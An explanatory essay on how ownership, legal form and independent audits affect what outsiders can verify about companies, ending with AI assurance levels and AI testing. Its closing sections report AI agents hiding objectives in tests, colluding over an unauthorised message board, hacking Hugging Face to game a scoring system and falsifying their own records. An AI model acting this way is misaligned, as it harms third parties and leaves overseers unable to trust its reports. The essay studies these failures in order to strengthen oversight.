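A developer could also evade the count by running experiments on outside computers that its log does not cover, which is the problem consolidation rules address in accounting. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report state explicitly that the company has run no such experiments. They want the reports moved into financial disclosures as soon as possible, so that a false statement would carry real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully.

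## How ownership and legal form affect what outsiders can find out

Accounting rules can define what a figure means, but people inside the company still prepare it. Whoever controls the company appoints those people and may gain or lose from what outsiders learn. Researchers have therefore asked whether some kinds of owners make a company's statements easier to believe. Most of the evidence concerns profits, because nearly every company has to calculate them.

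### Who controls a company

In a company with dispersed ownership, no single shareholder has enough votes to decide much. *Transparency, Financial Accounting Information, and Corporate Governance* traces research on this problem to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who argued in 1932 that hired managers, rather than shareholders, controlled America's listed companies. Someone who owns 0.01% of such a company has little reason to spend a month checking its claims, since other shareholders would get nearly all the benefit.

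A controlling owner is a person or body that can decide most votes or appoint most directors. It may be a founder, a family, another company or a government. Such an owner can watch the managers closely and has a strong reason to, but the other investors then depend on what the owner chooses to tell them.

An owner can also control a company while holding only a small part of it. In a pyramid, the owner controls one company, which controls a second, which may control a third. Dual-class shares, which carry unequal voting rights, have a similar effect within one company. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 10 shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares have one vote each. The founders have 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, but only a tenth of the profits.

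*Shareholder Democracy and the Challenge of Dual Class Share Structures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) argues that companies should have to disclose how each class of shares voted. Suppose outside investors hold a company's 90 ordinary shares and vote 72 of them for an outside safety audit, while the founders, whose shares carry more votes each, oppose it. If the company reported only the combined result, readers would see 38% support and could not tell that 80% of the outside shares had backed the audit.

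A government that owns enough of a company to control it can demand internal records without publishing them, and may also regulate the safety of the company's products. *Auditor Choice in Privatized Firms* (Omrane Guedhami, Jeffrey Pittman and Walid Saffar, 2009) examines 176 companies that governments in 32 countries had wholly or partly sold. The more of a company the government kept, the less likely the company was to hire one of the four largest international audit firms. Governments may prefer local auditors for reasons other than secrecy, so this is only indirect evidence that state-owned companies hide more.

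### How 13% of the profits can carry full control

Suppose a founder owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of company B, and B owns 51% of company C, which runs chemical plants. The founder chooses most of A's directors, who vote A's shares in B, and B's directors vote its shares in C. He therefore controls all three companies. If C earns $100 million and each company pays out everything it receives, B gets $51 million, A gets $26 million and the founder gets $13.3 million. His share of C's profits is:

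0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.133

The other investors in the three companies receive the remaining $86.7 million, but they can't outvote him at any level. A fourth layer would cut his share to 6.8% without reducing his control.

Suppose the founder also owns all of a private firm that inspects C's plants, and he has C pay $12 million for inspections worth $2 million. The extra $10 million goes to him. It also reduces C's profit by the same amount, which costs him $1.3 million through the pyramid, so his net gain is $8.7 million. He would gain $4.9 million if he held a direct 51% stake in C, and nothing if he owned all of it.

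The scheme works best if the other investors don't know what the inspections are worth. If they found out, they might sue or refuse to buy shares the next time C needed money. The founder therefore has a motive to record the payment under a broad heading such as "safety and maintenance", and he controls the people who choose the headings. C could even truthfully announce that it had spent $12 million on inspections.

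Investors who understand this motive but can't tell which founders act on it may discount the figures of every company with a similar structure. This suspicion then lowers the share price of an honest founder's company, unless he can offer proof that outsiders trust.

### Family companies in East Asia

Fan and Wong (2002), in *Corporate ownership structure and the informativeness of accounting earnings in East Asia*, looked for this discount at 977 listed companies in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand, each with an owner who held at least 20% of the votes. They used data that traced shareholdings back to the final owner. In these data, the owner's share of the profits is the product of the stakes along the chain, and the owner's share of the votes is the smallest voting stake in the chain. The founder in the example would have 13% of the profits and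 51% of the votes, a profit-to-vote ratio of 0.26. The average ratio in the sample was 0.85 and the lowest was 0.13, so most of the real gaps were much smaller than his.

If investors believe profit figures, the shares of companies that report high profits should tend to do better over the year. In 3,752 annual results from 1991 to 1995, this link was weaker the further the owner's votes exceeded his share of the profits. For an otherwise average company, a fall in the ratio of profit share to votes from 0.85 to 0.63 reduced the share-price return associated with a given profit by about 11%.

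Fan and Wong offer two explanations. Investors may suspect the owner of hiding what he takes from the company. Or the company may have secrets worth keeping from competitors and the public, such as political favours, and may concentrate control in a few hands to protect them. The results fit both explanations. The difference matters to shareholders because they could profit from the second kind of secret, but people who live near the company's plants have reason to worry in either case.

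The finding is also less firm than the average suggests. The effect of the gap was statistically significant in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand but not in the other three economies. A later comparison of 450 companies in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore found no significant effect. Investors might also give little weight to an accurate figure, so a weak share-price response does not show that the figure was inaccurate.

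*Corporate Ownership Structure and the Informativeness of Earnings* (Yeo, Tan and colleagues, 2002) found that investors could learn more from a company's profits as managers' stakes in it rose from a low level, but that the improvement stopped once the stakes were high. One possible explanation is that a modest stake gives managers the same interests as other shareholders, while a large one also protects them from being replaced.

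### Dual-class companies in the United States

American evidence gives some support to the idea that investors discount what insiders tell them. In *Earnings and dividend informativeness when cash flow rights are separated*, Francis, Schipper and Vincent (2005) used data from the 1990s to compare companies with dual-class shares to companies with a single class. Share prices generally followed profits less closely at the dual-class companies, but followed dividends at least as closely. A dividend is easier to check than a profit because shareholders receive the money. It also leaves insiders with less cash to divert.

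Investors have some reason to be cautious about dual-class companies. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* reports that as the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits widened, chief executives were paid more, managers were more likely to make acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth, and each dollar of cash the company held was worth less to outside shareholders.

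Palas, Solomon and colleagues (2023) found, however, that a larger gap did not lower the quality of financial reports, and they doubted that regulators would improve reporting by treating companies with large gaps differently. In data from 2012 to 2017, dual-class companies had better reports than single-class companies on measures such as how well their profits predicted later results. This may be because a founder whom shareholders can't remove feels less pressure to make each quarter look good.

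These results are compatible because the earlier research measured whether investors responded to reported profits, while the later research measured qualities of the profit figures themselves. The United States also tightened its audit rules in 2002, after Enron's collapse, so reports may have improved between the two periods. If dual-class companies' figures are now sound, their investors would benefit from an independent check that let them trust those figures.

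### Law and ownership in 31 countries

Leuz, Nanda and Wysocki (2003), in *Earnings management and investor protection*, asked why companies in some countries disguise their results more than companies in others. They checked the 1990 to 1999 accounts of 8,616 non-financial companies in 31 countries for four signs of manipulation, such as profits that varied much less than the cash coming in.

One of the four signs of manipulation is that a country's companies report many small profits and few small losses. A company that has narrowly lost money can often turn the loss into a small profit by changing an estimate, such as how much its customers will fail to pay. The researchers counted a result as small if it was within 1% of the company's assets. They ranked the countries on each sign and averaged the ranks, so a higher score means more manipulation.

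| Country | Shares held by the three largest owners | Small profits for each small loss | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| South Africa | 52% | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Japan | 13% | 4.0 | 20.5 |
| Germany | 50% | 3.0 | 21.5 |
| Italy | 60% | 4.2 | 24.8 |
| South Korea | 20% | 3.3 | 26.8 |
| Greece | 68% | 4.1 | 28.3 |

The ownership figures are medians for each country's ten largest privately owned non-financial companies. Across all 31 countries, manipulation was generally higher where ownership was more concentrated, but there were clear exceptions. Japan and South Korea had high manipulation scores despite fairly dispersed ownership, and South Africa had a low score despite concentrated ownership.

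Shareholders' legal rights and the quality of legal enforcement together explained 39% of the differences between countries in how honest company accounts were. Once the researchers allowed for these, ownership explained none of the remaining differences. Leuz and colleagues therefore see dispersed ownership and honest accounts as results of the same cause. Where the law stops insiders from taking much from the company, they have less to hide, and small investors are more willing to buy shares.

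The 39% is uncertain because it relies on a 1998 index of shareholders' rights in which Holger Spamann later found many errors. A national average also can't show whether ownership matters among companies under the same law. Strong laws might increase concealment in some cases, since insiders who break them face heavier penalties if someone finds out. The researchers acknowledge this effect but conclude that strong laws reduced concealment overall by leaving insiders less to take.

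### Private companies and political connections

*The Importance of Reporting Incentives* (David Burgstahler, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, 2006) compared private and listed companies in 13 European Union member states between 1997 and 2003, and found that private companies manipulated their profits more. Both kinds of company followed the same accounting rules, because EU rules then depended on a company's legal form and not on whether its shares traded on an exchange. Both groups manipulated profits less in countries with stronger legal systems.

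The owners and lenders of a private company can often ask to see its books, so they depend less on its published accounts, which the company may prepare mainly for tax purposes. A listed company has thousands of investors who can't ask for the books, and it may need to raise money from them again, so it has more reason to publish informative accounts. But companies choose whether to list, and those with cleaner accounts may find listing easier, so any difference in the accounts may not be due to listing alone.

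A company can also avoid outside scrutiny if it doesn't need outside money. Under President Suharto, who ruled Indonesia until 1998, businesses close to his family could get licences and cheap loans from state banks. Christian Leuz and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (2006) examined about 130 listed Indonesian companies in *Political Relationships, Global Financing, and Corporate Transparency*. They estimated each company's closeness to Suharto from how its share price moved on news about his health. If the shares fell sharply when he seemed ill, investors presumably thought the company depended on him.

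Companies closely connected to Suharto's government were less likely to sell shares or bonds to the public abroad, where they would have had to disclose more. After Suharto fell, many of them failed to build similar ties with the new government, performed worse than other companies, and then turned to foreign investors. This suggests that the connections had substituted for foreign money and the openness that came with it. However, the researchers used foreign securities as a sign of openness and did not measure how much the companies concealed.

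### The case for trusting nonprofits

If owners deceive because they can keep the proceeds, it might help to have no such owners. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, developed this argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). One of his examples is a relief agency that takes donations to feed people abroad. A donor in Ohio will probably never learn whether the food arrived. The argument has six steps:

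1. The people who pay for some goods and services can't judge what the provider delivers.
2. A provider can therefore save money by delivering less than it promised.
3. If the provider has owners who may take its profits, they can keep what it saves.
4. A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it may not distribute that profit to the people who control it.
5. Those people therefore gain less from deceiving donors or customers, and are less likely to do it.
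6. Donors and customers who know this have a reason to trust a nonprofit's claims more than those of a similar business.

Nursing homes fit the first step well, because residents may be too ill to judge their care and relatives see little of it. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit homes in *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes*. In 40 of them, all the statistically significant differences favoured the nonprofits, and in three they all favoured the for-profits. The rest were mixed or found no significant difference. This supports Hansmann's argument on average, but the many mixed results mean a family can't assume that a particular nonprofit home is good.

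The fifth step is the weakest, because people can gain from deception without receiving a dividend. A nonprofit's director may want a higher salary, a larger organisation or more public respect. A deeply committed director may also mislead donors to raise money for the cause. The fourth step depends on enforcement, and Hansmann acknowledged that many American states did little to police the ban on distributing profits.

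### Danish companies under foundation control

Foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies. The founder gives shares in the company to the foundation and can't take them back. The foundation has no shareholders of its own and uses its income from the company for purposes set out in its charter, often scientific research. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the medicine maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes.

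In *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017), Christa Børsting and Steen Thomsen found that Danish companies controlled by foundations had better reputations than other companies, paid employees more and kept them longer. These findings fit Hansmann's prediction that people will trust such companies. But a good reputation may reflect a company's age, success or charitable gifts, and it is not evidence that a particular statement is true.

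Foundations also differ in how well they supervise. Hansmann and Thomsen, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), found that companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management, for example by having fewer people serve on both. A foundation whose board consists largely of the company's managers can hardly act as a separate check on them. The finding doesn't show whether distance also makes companies more truthful.

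Novo Nordisk is a harder test because its case involved a safety warning. In 2010, American regulators approved its diabetes drug Victoza on condition that the company tell doctors about a possible risk of a rare thyroid cancer. A 2011 survey found that half of the primary care doctors polled did not know of the risk. According to the US Justice Department, some of the company's sales representatives then gave doctors the impression that the warning was mistaken or unimportant. In 2017, Novo Nordisk agreed to pay about $59 million to settle the government's claims, which remained allegations.

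The foundation could not pocket any profit from extra sales of Victoza, but the company, not the foundation, dealt with doctors. A company under foundation control still has managers with bonuses, sales staff with targets and, in Novo Nordisk's case, outside shareholders who own most of the stock. The ban on taking profits that Hansmann describes applies to none of them. The same problem arises wherever a nonprofit controls a business, as OpenAI's foundation does. This case shows that a foundation-controlled company can still mislead people, but one case can't show whether such companies do so more or less often than others.

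### American charities and the cost of fundraising

Charities have no outside shareholders, so they offer a simpler test of Hansmann's argument. Many American charities must file a public tax return that divides their spending between programmes, administration and fundraising. Donors and rating services prefer charities that spend little on fundraising, so a charity has a motive to report a low figure even though nobody can take its profits.

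*Getting What We Pay For* (2004), a study by researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University, found that 37% of charities that received at least $50,000 in private donations in 2000 reported spending nothing on fundraising. Some may have relied on volunteers or received their money from a related organisation, but it is hard to believe that more than a third raised that much without spending anything.

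In *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2006), Ranjani Krishnan, Michelle Yetman and Robert Yetman investigated charities that reported zero fundraising expenses. They compared tax returns with other evidence, including audited accounts, and concluded that at least some of the charities had spent money on fundraising without reporting it. Misreporting was less common among charities that used an outside accountant, but those charities may already have been more careful, so the accountants may not explain the whole difference.

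*Misreporting Fundraising* (Elizabeth Keating, Linda Parsons and Andrea Roberts, 2008) compares charities' tax returns with the reports that some states require on each telephone fundraising campaign. The state reports include how much donors gave and how much the calling company kept. If donors give $100,000 and the calling company keeps $80,000, the charity should report $100,000 in donations and $80,000 in fundraising costs on its tax return. If it reports only the $20,000 it received, the campaign appears to have cost nothing. Keating and her colleagues found that charities often misreported the costs of these campaigns. Some of the errors probably came from poor bookkeeping, but they would still mislead a donor who relied on the return.

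### Honest companies without evidence

Even if nonprofit control removed every motive to deceive, it would not give outsiders any evidence. Imagine 100 water companies, 20 of which have lead in their pipes. Ten of the 20 have tested their water and know about the lead, and the other ten have never tested. If all 100 companies have profit-seeking owners who hide bad results, they all claim their water is safe, and 20 of the claims are false. If they all have perfectly honest nonprofit owners, the ten that know about the lead admit it. The other 90 claim their water is safe, and ten of those claims, or 11%, are still false.

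Honesty roughly halves the error rate in this example, but customers still can't tell which ten companies are wrong. A laboratory that tested all the water could tell them, whoever owned the companies. Honesty has the same limit when an AI developer doesn't know whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

Nonprofit control can also remove people who might have looked for the evidence. A charity has no share price for analysts to study and no shareholders to sue over false statements. State attorneys general can investigate charities, but many have few staff for this work. Donors generally have no right to sue over how a charity runs itself. Hansmann's argument is therefore a better reason to expect fewer deliberate lies from nonprofits than to check them less.

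### Delaware public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware created its version in 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company take this form. Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation may pay all its profits to shareholders, so Hansmann's argument doesn't apply to it.

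The Delaware statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. It gives none of them priority. Suppose an AI developer could delay a model for six months of safety tests at a cost of $1 billion. Its directors could defend either choice, the delay as good for the public or an immediate release as good for shareholders and for customers who need the product.

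A court is unlikely to decide which choice was better. The statute protects directors if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. A claim that the board "balanced safety against profit" is therefore very hard to disprove. An outsider would have a better chance of showing that the board never discussed the subject, but would need the board's minutes.

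At least once every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone verify it unless its founding document or bylaws require that.

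A developer could satisfy these rules with a goal of advancing safe AI, measured by the number of safety papers it publishes. If it reported 40 papers, anyone who received the statement could check the number by counting them. But the count would be almost useless for judging whether its models were dangerous, and the board could choose a different measure two years later. If the company is listed, anyone who buys a share becomes a stockholder, so the statement is unlikely to stay private for long. A false figure could then also lead to a Rule 10b-5 claim if it affected the share price.

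Many other states have stricter reporting rules for similar companies, which they call benefit corporations. These companies must typically post an annual report on their websites that assesses their performance against a third-party standard. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he examined had complied. Most were small and little known, so a large company might be more likely to comply, but the states had given no one much reason to enforce the requirement.

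Delaware limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $10 billion, the threshold is $200 million, which only founders and large investors are likely to hold. In a listed company worth $400 billion, it is $2 million, or 0.0005% of the shares, so many more stockholders can sue. People whom the company's products might harm can't sue to enforce the duty, even though the directors must consider their interests.

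Stockholders can also abandon a public benefit corporation's public purpose by turning it into an ordinary company. Delaware at first required two-thirds of the shares to approve this change, but since 2020 a majority of the votes has generally been enough, unless the company's own rules require more. Founders with 53% of the votes and 10% of the profits could therefore make the change even if every other shareholder objected.

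## Independent audit and testing

An independent auditor can examine confidential evidence for outsiders who can't see it. How far outsiders should rely on the audit's findings depends on what the auditor saw, who chose and paid the auditor, and what the auditor could publish. A company's ownership and legal form may affect how willing it is to tell the truth, but they don't give outsiders any evidence.

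### The parts of an audit

A company that rents out 400 cranes might claim that an engineer inspected every one of them last year. Publishing its maintenance files might expose its customers' business, and few readers could interpret them. An auditor can read the files in confidence, knows how to spot gaps in them, and signs an opinion on the claim. The signature matters because an auditor that signs a careless opinion can lose its reputation or its licence, or have to pay damages.

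The opinion covers only the claim it names, so it could be favourable even if the engineers found half the cranes dangerous. The auditor also needs criteria, such as a list of the parts an engineer must examine. Otherwise, a quick look from the ground could count as an inspection.

Auditors usually check a sample of the evidence. If a company claims its engineers inspected all 400 of its cranes but they skipped 20, an auditor who picks 40 of the cranes' files at random has about a 12% chance of missing all 20. Checking 100 files reduces that chance to about 0.3%. These figures hold only if the auditor chooses the files, since a company that chose them could hand over 100 good ones.

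The level of assurance an auditor can offer depends on how much they check. An auditor who mainly questions managers and reads summaries can offer limited assurance. One who also tests the files and visits the site can offer reasonable assurance, which is higher but still short of certainty.

An auditor also needs to be independent of the client. In 2000, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it.

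Finally, the auditor and the company must decide who sees the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to a developer's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The summary should still state the scope and level of assurance, because a customer who learns only that the crane company "passed an independent audit" can't tell whether the auditor opened 40 files or 400.

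### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory the experiment covered hired and paid a private audit firm, which measured its air and water pollution during three visits a year. Among other safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

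Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

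1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

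The researchers also ordered repeat checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that the old audits were unreliable. The legal limit for fine particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met it, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat checks, 59% of the factories exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

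The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement. But some auditors under the new system still misreported, placing 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

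About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because factories discharged cleaner water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

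The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. Truthful audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

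### Which features of auditors' pay mattered

The experiment changed who paid the auditor, whether the factory could make the fee depend on the result, how large the fee was and, in the second year, whether accuracy earned a bonus. It changed these together with auditor assignment and repeat checks, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The central fund paid 45,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the higher fee would have worked alone, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money. Central payment would also have done little if factories could still have chosen a lenient auditor.

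There is separate but weaker evidence about the bonus. To score accuracy, the researchers calculated this difference for each pollutant and averaged the results:

d = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

If an auditor reports 140, the repeat reading is 200 and the standard deviation is 100, then d is (140 − 200) / 100, or −0.6. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000. When the bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The timing suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the rise.

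The same conflict of interest exists in other industries. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

In an AI version of the repeat check, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same model with the same settings. The developer would need to keep that exact version available, and the first evaluator would not need to know in advance which tests would be rerun.

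Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of factories, but there are few frontier AI developers and few organisations that can evaluate their models. An evaluator assigned to one developer this year would probably hope to work with it again. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when this takes long.

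### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit of a developer establishes. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the developer says.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and key staff | How a particular system performs in the auditor's own tests, assuming the developer's account of it is accurate |
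| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Whether the developer ran its tests as described and follows its policies in practice |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internal workings of all models; detailed logs; any other area of concern | How risky the company is as a whole, with a good chance of catching subtle errors and some deception |
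| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

An auditor at either of the lower levels may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. If a developer secretly trained a second model, an AAL-1 auditor who tested the first one thoroughly would probably never learn of it. An AAL-2 auditor might notice computing use that the developer couldn't explain, and would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the model customers use to confirm that they are the same.

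In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended it for all frontier developers. They wanted the most advanced developers to move to AAL-2 soon, and expected this to become feasible by around mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought no one could yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Some of the paper's contributors come from organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and these organisations could gain work if audits became common.

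Even a careful audit can mislead readers who apply it to something the auditor did not examine. An audit of a public model, for example, doesn't cover systems the developer uses only internally. A developer may also guard its public service closely but leave the model's files easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company.

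They also want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Suppose an auditor finds on 1 March that a model can't send email, and on 10 March the developer gives it an email tool. The finding was correct when the auditor made it, but anyone who relies on it on 11 March will wrongly believe that the system can't send email.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

A compliance review checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so it is narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues consider who should conduct a review, what the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect the developer's decisions and when to hold the review. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive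 approaches to each question.

These choices can lead to very different reviews of the same promise, even when both reviewers can truthfully call their work a third-party compliance review. Suppose a framework requires the developer to test every new model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks. One reviewer finds this rule in a policy document and reports that the developer complies. Another lists all the models the developer released during the year, picks several, checks the dates in their test logs and interviews the people who ran the tests. This second reviewer finds that one model was released two days before its tests finished.

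These reviews are relatively easy to judge because the developer has already written the criteria. This is also their main weakness, because a developer with a strict framework can fail while taking more care than one that passes with a lax framework. Anthropic's annual outside check is one such review.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives outsiders a smaller role in its 2025 account of third-party assessments. The account focuses on assessments of particular capabilities and safeguards, which can confirm or add to a developer's own work. A biologist who tests whether a model helps with a dangerous experiment may know far more about the subject than a general auditor. But if the developer decides when to invite the biologist and which model to provide, the assessment can't show whether the company keeps its other safety promises.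 Developers still have much of this discretion, although Illinois now mandates audits and California now has a law on auditors.

### What behavioural tests can't establish

Most outside testing of AI models is behavioural, meaning the evaluator gives a model tasks and studies what it does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments and companies expect too much from such tests. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and compared the evidence each seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. Each of the seven they studied most closely had at least one claim that didn't match this access. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme came closest to a full match because many of its claims are narrow enough to test.

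Tests may not be able to confirm that something is absent, such as a hidden objective that a model pursues against its developer's wishes. If a model with such an objective behaves well whenever it is tested, its results will be the same as those of a model without one. Researchers have found that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. More tests of the same kind would not help if the model recognised them all.

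Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model treats two groups of people differently. Such testing can also prove that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a test computer, the evaluator doesn't need to look inside the model to know that it can.

The best reply is that a safety judgement rarely requires proof of absence, and a test can still make a hidden objective less likely. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance of one at p. Models without a hidden objective always pass the test, and models with one pass with probability m. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is:

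p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and every model with a hidden objective can pass the test, m is 1 and the probability that a model that passed has a hidden objective is still 10%. If half of them can pass, that probability falls to 5.3%, and if one in ten can, to 1.1%. The dispute is therefore largely about m, the share of models with hidden objectives that pass. Evaluators can study m by training models with known hidden objectives and measuring how many their tests catch, but a more capable model may hide its objective better than the ones they trained.

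A developer can also seek safeguards that work even if a model has a hidden objective. *AI Control* (Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studies how to use an untrusted model while other systems and people check its work. An evaluator can test these safeguards by trying to defeat them, which is easier than proving that a model has no bad intentions. The result still depends on whether the evaluator attacks as skilfully as the model could.

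Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside models. They cite research in which a simple detector, using a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in staged scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If deception were rare, most of the responses it flagged at those rates would be honest. For example, if 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the detector would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to run such detectors, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone.

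### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation as well as its findings, so outsiders can see much of what the investigators could and couldn't check.

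The investigators planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind most of the attack.

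The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received a hacking task that was impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to trick the automated scoring system. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that system worked. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

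The case also shows that an agent can falsify the records investigators rely on. In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agent's reasoning showed clear interest in tampering with its own record, and about 7% contained some falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators noted in their draft reports that this evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided a much larger set. To test the larger set's coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. This check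 was useful, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the investigators had to rely partly on the company's word that it had not altered them.

There was too much evidence for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR reported that the analysis agents made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it.

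The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would work, among other things. The agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after the agreed period ended on 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not confirm its claims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR proposal for outsiders to examine the causes and remedies too. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

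METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. But it had agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore tell that some information is missing, even if they can't tell what it is.

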